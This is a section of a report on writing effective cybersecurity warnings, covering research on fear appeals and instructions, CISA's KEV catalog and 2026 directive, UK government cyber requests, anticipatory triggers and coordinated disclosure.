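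Some researchers still reject fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors them and the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention charity, considers them ineffective. A stricter meta-analysis by three critics, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), looked only at behavior and found no reliable overall effect in eight studies (d = 0.11). Frightening messages did better, though, when people believed both that the recommended action would work and that they could carry it out. Critics and supporters therefore agree that a frightening message needs to offer a remedy.

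#### How far this applies to organizations

All of these experiments concern individuals. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, and about half of the samples were aged 18 to 22. The effect was also much smaller for less personal dangers, at 0.13 for driving and 0.06 for environmental and social issues, compared with 0.55 for cancer. A flaw in an employer's software is probably closer to an environmental issue than to cancer in how personal it is.

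An administrator's self-efficacy also depends on things a message cannot supply, such as authority to restart a server or money for a contractor. She may be right to doubt that she can act, in which case encouragement won't help, but suggesting a step she is allowed to take might.

One other result probably does carry over. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing a person's own risk made people more likely to intend to act and to act, while evidence was mixed for messages that stressed only how terrible the harm would be. One of the health messages they describe gave the share of women who develop breast cancer and added "You also run that risk!" A sender can show a company its own risk by naming the product versions and settings that create it, without using frightening language.

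### Adding instructions to weather warnings

Some researchers have tested instructions by adding them to real warnings. The US National Weather Service posts automatic tornado warnings on Twitter. The text lists the places at risk and an end time, and an attached graphic shows a map and the numbers of people, schools and hospitals in the area. The posts did not include advice on what to do.

Sutton, Fischer and Wood (2021), in *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, showed 273 students one of four versions of a warning for Lexington, Kentucky. The first was the original. The second had "TAKE COVER NOW" in the text, along with a warning symbol. In the third, the researchers replaced the exposure figures in the graphic with advice to move to an interior room on the lowest floor and keep away from windows. The fourth had both changes. The students then watched a short video about cats, to put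 some distance between the message and the questions, and rated their reactions from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Original | Text changed | Graphic changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the message | 3.84 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| Could decide what to do | 3.61 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.14 |
| Could carry out the actions | 3.10 | 4.05 | 4.28 | 4.23 |
| Actions would keep them safe | 3.09 | 3.95 | 4.12 | 4.18 |
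| Believed the warning | 4.36 | 4.49 | 4.62 | 4.38 |
| Would look for more information first | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.81 | 3.76 |

Adding instructions, wherever they appeared, improved the first four ratings and did not significantly change the last two. The largest gains were in efficacy, but the researchers' measure exaggerates them. Students rated statements such as "The actions in the warning will keep me safe", and the original warning contained no actions, so students who saw it had little reason to agree. The gain of about half a point in deciding what to do is more convincing because that question made sense for every version.

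In the last row, students who had instructions were just as likely to say they would look for more information before acting. This is a problem for the idea that instructions shorten that search, which Lindell and Perry blame for much of the delay after a warning. Most of the students had been under tornado warnings before, and perhaps checking the radar or the television is a habit that no wording can change. The third version is still useful to a sender with little space, because students who saw advice in place of the exposure figures felt no less at risk than those who saw the original.

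A follow-up, *You Have to Send the Right Message* (2023), extended the test to snow squalls and dust storms, which fewer people know how to handle. For all three hazards, messages with advice in both the text and the graphic improved understanding, belief, the ability to decide and both kinds of efficacy, whether or not people had experience of such warnings. Neither experiment measured behavior, so they don't show whether people who understood the advice would follow it.

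### Rewriting a notice to system administrators

Evidence about what people did comes from the computer scientist Ariana Mirian, who spent about a year and a half inside the IT team at the University of California, San Diego, and described the work in a talk, *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation* (2023). The university still had many physical servers of its own, and their administrators were not installing security updates.

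The team had been emailing these administrators every week to tell them that their systems had critical or high-severity flaws and to ask them to "patch within 24 hours". Each entry in the email listed the machine's name and address, its technical contact and a count of flaws, such as one of the highest severity and eight of the next. To find out what the flaws were, an administrator had to log in to an account on Qualys, a separate scanning service. The email was urgent and quite specific about who was at risk, but it did not describe the danger or the remedy.

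Mirian and the team redesigned the message. Each new email dealt with one kind of problem, such as missing Windows security updates, and included instructions for installing them. An attached spreadsheet listed every affected machine, with the full name and standard reference number of each flaw. The overall patching rate rose from 3% to 78%.

This gain is far larger than those in most notification experiments, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and several things changed at once. Mirian mentions no control group, does not define the patching rate and gives no number of machines. The team also built a new system for sending the notices, and the emails stopped looking the same every week. In interviews, administrators said the old email was easy to ignore because it always looked the same, so some of the improvement may be due to novelty and may fade. The administrators also knew the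 researcher, which could have made them more cooperative.

Even if the new content accounted for only a quarter of the rise, it would have added about 19 percentage points. An effect that large is plausible here because the administrators worked for the sender, their addresses were correct, and patching was their job. The campaign by Stock and colleagues had none of these advantages, and most of its reports went unread.

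The remaining 22% is also informative. Administrators updated browsers and the video-call program Zoom faster and more often than operating systems, probably because updating an operating system means taking the machine offline. Some teams updated on a fixed monthly schedule, and a notice could arrive before their date. Others had permission to leave certain machines unpatched and assumed the notices took this into account. Clearer writing would not have removed these obstacles, but a sender who knew about them could have asked for something people were able to do.

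### Persuasive wording when the instructions are already there

*Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested whether more persuasive wording adds anything to a notice that already contains the problem and the remedy. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and site owners have to keep its settings up to date. In the larger of two rounds, in March 2018, the researchers sent about 21,000 notices to owners of sites with outdated or faulty settings and left 8,000 sites as a control group. Every notice identified the fault, explained why it mattered and gave steps for fixing it.

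For one fault, an incomplete set of the certificates that prove a site's identity, the researchers wrote two versions of the notice. One stressed the risks of data tampering, browser warnings that block the page, and damage to the site's reputation. The other explained the technical cause. For two other faults, they compared a general subject line with a more technical one. They detected no difference in remediation from any of these changes, or from writing to owners in their own language instead of English.

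The version about harm to visitors is the closest this research comes to testing a more alarming tone, but the test is limited because the fault was fairly mild. Most browsers could find the missing certificates themselves, so an owner who checked the site would often have seen nothing wrong. The test resembles the German letters about exposed settings pages, where describing the attack did not help and may have made things worse. A test with a flaw that attackers were already using might have a different result.

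Spam filters stopped most of the notices in most other notification experiments, but not in this one. Google sent some of the notices through Search Console, a service that site owners sign up for, and recipients read about 60% of those. Even so, only 7% to 34% of the notified sites, depending on the fault, had fixed it after 56 days, and the notices accounted for less than ten percentage points of that. Some owners objected that removing old encryption methods would shut out visitors with old devices, or that their systems did not support the recommended methods. A couple asked for a tool to check whether their repair had worked. Owners of popular sites were less likely to make the repair, perhaps because the notice reached a marketing employee or because changes take longer in a large organization.

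Zeng and colleagues also followed 715 sites after the main browsers had announced that they would soon stop trusting the sites' certificates. About 90% of the owners replaced the certificates in time. Sending them a notice made no detectable difference, because the browsers' threat, which came with a date, had already prompted owners to act.

Adding missing instructions may help a lot, while extra persuasion may add little once the instructions are there. That would explain the contrast with San Diego, where administrators went from receiving a count of unnamed flaws to receiving a named flaw with a remedy, whereas Zeng and colleagues compared two notices that were already good. A sender with an hour to improve a warning should therefore first find out what recipients need to do and whether they can do it, and work on the persuasive wording last.

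### Concern about AI is not action

Campaigners who want people to take AI risks seriously can tell stories or cite statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by honours student Tabi Ward, that compared the two. The researchers wrote short texts about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. For each risk, they wrote one version about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. Each of the 1,794 participants, recruited in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, read one text, and the researchers measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

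Concern rose after every kind of text, but it rose more after stories about individual victims than after statistics. Readers rated the stories as more vivid, and this difference statistically explained the gap. All the participants read something about AI risk, so part of the overall rise may come from answering the same questions twice. This problem does not affect the comparison between stories and statistics.

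Other recent evidence supports this. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which people at first dismissed catastrophic AI risks as conjecture. In a second round, moderators told participants about a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the larger risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them. However, participants were only giving opinions in a discussion and did not have to act on them.

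How vivid a danger seems does not show how likely or serious it is. The most compelling text in Ward's study was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one that described a hypothetical future rather than a reported event. A real case can help recipients of a warning picture what might happen, but it is not a substitute for a probability.

In Lindell and Perry's sequence, concern helps people answer the first two questions, whether there is a real threat and whether they need to act. It contributes little to the other three questions of what can be done, which option is best and whether to do it now. Fear also doesn't point people toward any particular action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of driving experiments, cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argued that you can't tell from someone's fear alone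 whether they will sell shares, check the forecast or run away.

Few studies check whether concern turns into action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus information with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in vaccination rates. One study cannot settle the matter, but vaccination is a single, quick action that one person can decide on alone. If fear has trouble producing that, a chief executive's worry about AI is unlikely by itself to produce a new security budget.

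Raising concern is a reasonable goal when the action sought is an opinion or a vote. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment in which 1,200 Americans were randomly assigned to a control group or to read articles with different emotional tones. Frightening articles raised people's sense of the risk the most, but hopeful ones raised support for regulating AI the most, apparently because readers came to think regulation would work. If so, response efficacy (the belief that an action will work) matters even when the action is supporting a law.

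### How alarming to sound

A warning should sound as serious as the evidence justifies, and no more. Frightening wording makes warnings modestly more effective on average, mostly by changing what individuals say they intend to do, and much of that gain depends on the remedy offered with it. If a sender always uses the strongest words, readers also can't tell from the wording which risks are the worst.

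Plain facts can convey a lot of urgency. "Attackers who get in can read every customer record" is more alarming than "this is an extremely critical vulnerability", and a manager can check it. If the recipient has a legal duty to fix the problem, that belongs in the message too, since mentioning the duty persuaded German site owners more than appealing to privacy did.

The rest of the space should go to instructions. Five rules follow from the evidence, though it supports some better than others.

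**A warning should ask for only a few steps.** The San Diego team dealt with one kind of problem per email, and fear appeals do better when they ask for a one-time action. The sender should decide which recommendations matter instead of listing fifteen and leaving the recipient to choose. General good practice, such as training staff to spot suspicious emails, can go in a separate document.

The first step in a warning should be the one that removes the most risk for the least work, because many recipients will stop after it. None of the experiments above varied the order of steps, so this advice is based on reasoning, not on a direct test. The order matters most when a quick measure can protect a system while the full repair waits for approval.

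**Each step should be assigned to a named role.** "Organizations should review their exposure" gives the task to nobody in particular, whereas a manager can find "the Farlink administrator." Senders rarely know how a company divides its work, but they usually know what kind of access a step requires, so they can name the role. Without a named role, a step can stall as it did at the Australian health agency, where teams spent weeks waiting for each other.

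**A warning should ask only for what its recipients can do.** Asking a team that updates its servers once a month to do so within 24 hours mostly teaches the team to ignore such requests. It helps to show a draft to two or three people who would have to act on it and ask what would stop them. If some recipients cannot take the main step, the warning should also give them a second-best one.

**Recipients should be able to tell whether they have finished**, preferably in a few minutes and without buying anything. They can't do that with an instruction like "Ensure that systems are secure." One way to make checking possible is a free online tool, like the one mentioned in the German messages about Google Analytics. Recipients also need the details that identify each affected machine. UC San Diego's *Vulnerability Notifications*, a guide to its current notices, describes a notice about banned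 network equipment that goes to the machine's primary contact and lists the machine's address, its manufacturer and the time it was last on the network.

Applied to the invented Farlink warning, the rules might produce this:

> 1. Farlink administrator: switch off web login under Settings, then Access. This blocks the attack at once. Staff can still connect through the desktop program.
> 2. IT manager: open your Farlink web address on a phone that is not using the company network. If a login page appears, step 1 did not work.
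> 3. Farlink administrator: install version 4.4, which removes the flaw. The server will be offline for about 20 minutes. After the installation, you can switch web login back on.
>
> If you cannot install version 4.4, leave web login off.
> These steps do not remove an attacker who has already broken in.

Each action comes with a few words on what it achieves, the best-supported kind of efficacy information. The last line lowers response efficacy a little, but without it, a company that followed all three steps and then found an intruder who had been there since April would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

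## Setting deadlines, duties and checks

The Farlink warning now lists the steps an administrator should take but sets no deadline. She has no duty to follow it, and the sender will not find out whether she did. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a warning system with a deadline, a legal duty for some recipients and a check on the result. Security companies have measured how organizations respond to it.

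### What a KEV entry contains

Since November 2021, CISA has published the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers already use. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a study for the security ratings company Bitsight, gives three conditions for an entry:

- The flaw has a CVE number, its reference in a worldwide register of flaws.
- CISA has evidence that attackers have tried to use the flaw, whether or not they succeeded. A researcher's demonstration is not enough, and neither is a stranger scanning for vulnerable machines.
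- Organizations can do something about it, which usually means installing a patch.

Each entry in CISA's catalog names the flaw, the action to take and a due date, and shows whether criminals are known to have used the flaw in ransomware attacks, which lock up a victim's data for money. The due date is compulsory only for US federal civilian agencies, which must obey CISA's binding directives. Other organizations may follow the directives voluntarily. CISA created the catalog through one of these directives, BOD 22-01.

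An entry covers most of the six parts of specificity. It states that attackers are using the flaw now instead of giving a probability, which is probably more persuasive than most estimates. But a company without an inventory still can't tell from the entry whether it runs the product. The entry also has no test for whether the repair worked.

The catalog is also selective. CISA estimated that attackers had used less than 4% of known flaws. By Edwards's count, the catalog was adding about 17 entries a month in 2023, while the wider register grows by tens of thousands a year. A security team that reads only the catalog therefore skips most of the flaws that nobody is attacking.

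### Whether listing speeds up repairs

Bitsight scans organizations' public-facing systems over the internet, so it can detect flaws without asking permission or installing anything. Edwards covered more than a million organizations and about a fifth of the catalog. He estimated repair times with a method from medical research on patient survival, measuring from when Bitsight first detected the flaw at each organization. Organizations that still had the flaw at the last scan stayed in the calculation.

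Organizations took a median of 175 days to fix a flaw listed in CISA's catalog and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Listing may not account for the whole gap, because the listed flaws were also more severe. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample had the top severity rating, "critical", compared with 30% of the unlisted ones, and organizations fix critical flaws sooner whether or not CISA lists them.

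Edwards compared flaws of equal severity to remove this difference. Organizations fixed critical listed flaws 2.6 times as fast as critical unlisted ones, and high-severity listed flaws 1.8 times as fast. They fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether listed or not. Attackers were using the medium-severity listed flaws too, and CISA had set deadlines for them, so the catalog seems to have had little influence on how fast they were fixed. Perhaps many teams sort their work by severity score and never reach the medium flaws, listed or not.

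The catalog may not have caused even the 2.6-fold gap for critical flaws. A flaw that attackers are using gets news coverage and urgent messages from the software's maker, and some organizations see the attacks in their own logs. CISA also lists only flaws with an available remedy, while some unlisted flaws may have had none. A fair test would compare two groups of equally dangerous flaws, one listed and one not, but CISA has good reason not to withhold entries for an experiment.

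Flaws with shorter deadlines mostly got fixed faster, but the deadlines may not be the reason, because CISA tends to give the shortest ones to the worst flaws. Flaws with a one-week deadline were nearly twice as likely as others to be linked to ransomware. In nearly every group, the median repair took longer than the deadline allowed.

Overall, organizations fixed 40% of listed flaws on time, but the rate was more than 60% for BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows, and about 9% for one in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Sixteen flaws had no on-time repairs. For at least one of these, that was because Bitsight began looking for the flaw only in September 2023 and saw only the organizations that were late to fix it. The 40% is therefore probably a little too low.

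#### Agencies that had to obey

A better comparison is between organizations that faced the same flaw and deadline but had different duties. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organizations to fix a listed flaw by its deadline, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, for example, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organizations fixed 34.2%.

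The duty is a plausible cause of the gap, but agencies also differ from the average organization in ways that help them. They are large, and organizations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster in Edwards's data. CISA also scans agencies' public-facing systems, and the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing a date, so fear of a fine does not explain the 15-point gap.

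Better evidence on legal duties is scarce. Nurse (2025), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, a review of why organizations do or don't patch, counts legal and regulatory requirements among the main motives, which fits the German site owners' response to a legal framing. But Nurse found little data on whether orders from US agencies had changed what organizations did. One of these orders concerned a flaw in Log4j, a component hidden inside a huge number of programs. On December 17, 2021, CISA told agencies to deal with the flaw by December 23 and report back by December 28. A separate reporting date is useful because the sender then knows when to start following up.

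About 90% of owners replaced their old website certificates in time after browser makers threatened to stop trusting them, which makes the 15-point gap look small. Owners who missed the deadline would have lost visitors without any official having to notice. But replacing a certificate is also much less work than updating a server that other programs depend on, so the threat of losing visitors does not explain the whole difference.

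### More flaws than people can fix

According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43. The figures cover more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

The two medians, Bitsight's 175 days and Verizon's 43, are not evidence of a fourfold improvement, because they are based on different organizations, flaws and definitions of "fixed". *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a third median of nine days from Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records.

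| Source | Who detected the flaw | What the median measures | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | Bitsight, from outside | Time until an organization no longer showed the flaw | 175 days |
| Verizon | Mostly organizations' own scanning tools | Time until full resolution | 43 days |
| Abbasi | Qualys's scanning tools | Time from detecting a flaw to closing it | 9 days |

An organization that pays for a scanning tool has already decided to look for flaws. Bitsight also covers organizations that never look, and forgotten servers that nobody has updated in years. Its sample included Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014. Anyone who still had it in 2023 was unlikely to fix it in three weeks, and such cases raise the median repair time.

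The nine-day and 43-day figures probably differ because they count different things. Suppose a company has the same flaw on 100 machines. It updates 90 of them within nine days, but the last old server waits until day 43 for a maintenance slot. The typical machine was fixed within nine days, but the company was exposed for 43. The longer figure better reflects the risk because an attacker needs only one vulnerable machine.

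Comparisons within one series are safer, and there the recent trend is bad. In 2025, 35% of the copies of KEV flaws in Qualys's data were still open four weeks after listing, up from 27% in 2024. Abbasi argues that security teams had more to do but did not slow down, because the median of nine days held steady and they closed more flaws than ever. The number of copies rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. Some of that growth could reflect more machines under Qualys's scanners. Verizon's count per organization avoids most of this problem, and it also rose, from a median of 11 KEV flaws to fix in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

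Abbasi concludes that manual repair has reached its limit and that companies need automatic patching. Qualys sells tools for this, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a short list of top priorities helps people only while they have time to finish it. The KEV catalog had passed 1,500 entries by February 2026. When every entry is due in two or three weeks, a team that cannot meet all the deadlines has to choose between them with no help from the sender.

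### The 2026 directive

On June 10, 2026, CISA changed how it sets the dates. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a new binding directive under which the urgency of a repair depends on four questions:

1. Can anyone on the internet reach the machine?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does a successful attacker get partial or total control of the machine?

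CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw that has a CVE number, so each agency has to answer only the question about its own machine. This division of work is sensible because the sender knows the flaw and the recipient knows the network. Two machines with the same flaw can now have different deadlines, whereas a KEV entry used to set one date for every affected machine. ExecutiveGov reports that the directive revokes BOD 22-01 and an older directive on internet-facing systems. The KEV catalog continues.

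A flaw that meets all four conditions has a three-day deadline, including weekends. The same deadline also covers a listed flaw on an exposed machine if the attack can be automated or if it gives total control. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, lists the other deadlines as 14 days, 60 days and the next system upgrade. Most KEV deadlines had been 14 to 21 days.

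Agencies must also check whether an attacker broke in before they installed the patch, a problem the Farlink steps could only mention. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the deadlines CISA's guidance sets for this work. Within two hours of a listing, a team works out whether the flaw falls in the urgent tier. Within 24 hours it saves evidence that would be lost when the machine is switched off, and then installs the patch, because patching first can destroy the evidence. By the end of the third day it writes a report.

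#### Can agencies meet a three-day deadline?

CISA argues that its deadlines are feasible because few flaws are in the top tier. In its analysis of one large agency, 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that letting those wait would free time for the urgent repairs. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports these figures along with doubts from Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA. He expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

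The two views are fairly close. One percent can still be a large number, since an agency with 50,000 open flaws would have 500 urgent ones. CISA described a single agency, which may not be typical. Edwards's data also give reason for doubt, because agencies with a week to fix a critical flaw did so only a little more than half the time.

The law firm Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It adds that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed. An agency that has severe difficulty installing a patch is supposed to contact CISA.

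In the formula from the second section, all four questions concern p, the probability of harm, or L, the loss, and none covers how hard the repair is. A flaw in a web browser and one in a hospital's patient records system could therefore get the same three-day deadline, although C, the cost of acting, is far higher for the records system. CISA partly addresses this problem by accepting other ways to reduce the danger. An agency can switch the machine off or take it off the internet, often in an afternoon, and install the patch later. A three-day deadline is much more reasonable for these steps than for the full repair.

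Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and must start meeting the timelines by December 7, 2026, so as of December 5 there is no compliance record yet. FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval program for cloud services, set the same date for matching rules that its cloud providers must adopt.

CISA was setting very short deadlines before December. On Tuesday, October 27, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a CISA order about flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Attackers could use the flaws to take over a government web server without a password, and it was unclear how often they had succeeded.

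Under the directive, CISA can check repairs without relying on agencies' own accounts of them. Agencies must keep giving CISA access to scan their systems and, as CISA (2026) announced, confirm every quarter which internet addresses are theirs. The scans depend on these confirmations because CISA cannot scan a server it does not know about.

### Three requests to Britain's largest companies

In October 2025 the British government sent companies a warning that set no deadline and imposed no duty. Four ministers and the heads of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Crime Agency wrote to the chief executives and chairs of every company in the FTSE 350, the 350 largest on the London stock market. The letter's web page, *Ministerial letter on cyber security to leading UK companies* (UK government, 2025), also lists some other leading firms as recipients.

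The UK government's letter *Making cyber security a board responsibility* (2025) opens with a warning that attacks are becoming "more intense, frequent and sophisticated" and that the threat "requires an urgent collective response". The ministers then ask boards to treat cyber risk as a priority and use a government code of practice. They also ask companies to register for Early Warning, a free NCSC service that tells organizations about possible attacks on their networks, and to require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections.

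The letter was better than a general appeal to be vigilant. It made only three requests, and the ministers gave some evidence that the certificate works, since certified organizations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. (Careful companies are probably more likely both to get certified and to avoid attacks, so the certificate may not explain the whole difference.) But the letter set no deadline for any of the requests. The only reply the ministers wanted was confirmation of receipt and the name of a senior contact, so a company could answer in full without doing anything about security.

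The requests also differ greatly in effort. One employee can register for a free service quickly, while requiring suppliers to hold a certificate may mean renegotiating thousands of contracts. Nurse notes that awareness of Cyber Essentials in the UK was still below 30% in 2024, so many suppliers would first have had to learn what it was.

The next spring, the government added deadlines. Companies that sign the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* promise to register for Early Warning within one month, join a tool for checking suppliers' certificates within two, and have all board members take NCSC training within three. They also publish the signed declaration on their websites. Professional Security reports that a minister wrote to 180 major businesses encouraging them to sign.

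Few large companies signed the pledge. At the launch on July 7, 2026, the government named 70 founding signatories. Fewer than 15 were in the FTSE 350, or about 4% of the companies that had received the letter nearly nine months earlier. The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* reports that 20 of the 70 were major government suppliers, which had received a separate invitation. Several others were small security consultancies, which also benefit from the publicity of signing. The list of signatories in the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026) had ten more names by July 10, again mostly small firms, and by July 20 it also included the outsourcing company Serco and the Bristol Port Company.

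#### What the low turnout means

Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank, agreed that the number was low but would be surprised if most FTSE 350 companies did not already meet an equivalent standard. MacColl asked why they would go through Cyber Essentials when many hold certificates with far more controls. This is a good reply about the companies' own defenses, but a weaker one to the third request, because a bank's excellent security does not show that its payroll supplier is secure.

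Signing the pledge is also a poor measure of whether a company acts. A company might do everything in the pledge but refuse to sign because its lawyers dislike public promises. The UK government wrote of an "excellent response from industry" to the letter, but did not say on its page about the pledge how many companies replied or what they did.

Registrations for Early Warning would be the best available measure of the letter's effect. Registering takes little effort, and the NCSC knows who has registered, so a company can't falsely claim to have done it. Burges Salmon's *Security Minister urges UK businesses to strengthen cyber resilience* gives a starting figure of more than 13,000 organizations around the time of the letter. Counting how many FTSE 350 companies joined in the following three months would show the letter's effect much better than a signing ceremony.

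The pledge had deadlines and still drew few signatures, so the episode does not prove that a deadline would have worked. Missing the deadlines has no consequence, because the government cannot enforce the pledge. MacColl thinks the pledge may be a step towards regulation, since a poor response would give ministers a reason to say that voluntary measures had failed. The main law under discussion, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is not expected to take effect until 2028.

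#### A regulator's promise to check

On April 21, 2026, shortly after ministers had published an open letter about AI and cyber attacks, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the hacking abilities of new AI models. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Ofcom director Natalie Black (2026) told the operators, which already had legal security duties, to assess the risk and "take appropriate mitigating action" in line with those duties. Black also pointed them to an NCSC assessment framework and promised that Ofcom would be in touch "to take stock of progress".

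A compliance manager who reads that sentence knows that somebody with legal powers will ask what the company did, and so has a reason to start a file. But the letter gives no date for the call and does not specify what would count as progress. "Appropriate" action could mean a two-page risk assessment or a new security team. Ofcom could have fixed both problems with one more sentence, for example by asking the company to send, by June 30, a list of its internet-facing systems with known flaws and a repair date for each. The recipient would then also know where to begin.

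### Triggers agreed in advance

A deadline starts to run only when someone issues the warning, and the recipient may spend most of the time getting approval and money. The parties can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on a measurable signal, the level that triggers action, what the action is, who takes it and who pays. Action can then start without a meeting when the signal reaches that level.

Humanitarian agencies use the term anticipatory action for aid that is agreed in advance and released when a forecast warns of a disaster. Relief money normally arrives long after a flood. In July 2020, forecasts of river flow showed that the Jamuna River in Bangladesh was about to flood severely, which triggered a cash payment under a prior agreement. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund released the money faster than it had ever released cash before, and the World Food Programme sent it to about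 23,000 very poor households a week before the local flood peak, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The importance of being timely in climate disaster response*. Each household received enough for about two weeks of food spending through a mobile phone account.

The flood came quickly and COVID-19 restrictions limited staff movements, so the program missed some eligible households. This let researchers measure the effect by comparing households that received the cash with similar ones that did not. CSAE, an Oxford University center for research on African economies, reports that recipients were 52% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. They also moved family members and livestock to safety and stocked up on food. In Lydia Poole's account of the study, recipients were 12.5% more likely to evacuate, and three months later their children were 3.8% more likely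 to have eaten three meals the previous day.

These results are encouraging but call for some caution. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, put the reduction in days without food at 36%, so the size of the effect depends on the analysis. The comparison was not randomized, although some households missed out more because of logistics than need. It also compared cash before a flood with no cash, rather than with the same cash a month later, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from being early. But evacuating and stocking up help only before the water arrives, which suggests that timing mattered.

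The Bangladeshi families' response also differs from most others in this report because they received the means to act along with the reason to act. A household that knows a flood is coming but cannot afford a boat is in the same position as a security team that knows about a flaw but has no budget to repair it.

BOD 26-04 is a trigger of this kind for federal agencies. When CISA adds a flaw to the catalog, the answers to four questions settle the deadline, and the team already knows its first task. Companies can write their own version. For Farlink it might be:

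> If Farlink appears in the KEV catalog and our web login is on, the on-duty administrator switches the login off within four hours, at any time of day, and tells the IT manager afterwards. The IT manager decides within three working days whether to keep it off. The company has set aside £10,000 a year for overtime and outside help.

The Australian health agency needed months to get a price quote approved. Under this rule, the urgent step requires no approval, and the money is already available. The administrator on duty can also interrupt a service at 3 a.m. without risking her job. That protection may be the most valuable part of the rule, since the Kerr County dispatcher had to find a supervisor before sending an alert.

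Triggers will sometimes fire when there is no danger. In Bangladesh a false alarm would have done little harm, because poor families would still have used the money, but a hospital that shuts down its records system unnecessarily may harm patients. The company should reserve automatic triggers for steps it can reverse quickly, like switching off a login page, and leave a manager to decide on the rest. It should also test the trigger once or twice a year on an ordinary working day, because the on-duty administrator may not have the password.

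## Giving detail without helping attackers

The Farlink warning names the versions and the setting that let attackers in. An administrator needs those details to check her own system, but a criminal can use them to choose which companies to attack. A sender may have good reason to hold back part of what it knows. AI companies have another reason, because some of their best evidence about what their models can do would also help competitors.

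A warning can often be specific without helping attackers much. Defenders mostly need to know whether they have the product, what to do and by when, while attackers need to know how to exploit the flaw. Describing the attack did not help in the German experiment with exposed files, so a general warning probably loses little by leaving it out. The conflict is greatest before a fix exists, when even "versions 4.0 to 4.3 with web login on" can show attackers where to look and defenders may have nothing to install.

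### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers usually deal with this through coordinated disclosure, which has four steps:

1. The person who found the flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The two sides agree on a publication date, or the finder applies a standard one. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which often acts as go-between, normally publishes 45 days after the first report. Google's Project Zero team allows 90.
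3. The maker writes a fix and releases it.
4. The maker and the finder publish a description of the flaw so that users know why to update.

The date matters because a maker who expects no publication can leave a flaw unfixed for years. But publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what the maker changed, and attack anyone who has not updated. Verizon reported a median of 43 days to fix a KEV flaw completely, which gives a rough idea of how long attackers have.

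Secrecy is most useful before a fix is released. After that, attackers can find out which versions are affected anyway, and a vague warning mainly hinders the people who need to update. If attackers are already using the flaw before a fix exists, secrecy protects few people, and the sender should publish a workaround at once. Project Zero shortens its disclosure deadline to seven days in such cases.

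### Sharing labels

A sender often wants to tell more people than the maker but fewer than everyone. The Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of incident response teams called FIRST maintains, gives senders labels for this:

- **RED:** only the individuals who received the message may see it.
- **AMBER:** recipients may share it inside their organization and with clients who need to know. A stricter form, AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
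- **GREEN:** recipients may share it within their community, such as security teams in the same industry, but not publicly.
- **CLEAR:** anyone may share it.

A sender can write several versions of one warning, each with its own label. A RED message to Farlink's maker would explain exactly how the attack works. An AMBER message to companies that run Farlink would list the traces an intruder leaves in the logs. Attackers would change those traces if they knew defenders were looking for them. A CLEAR message would tell everyone to switch off web login.

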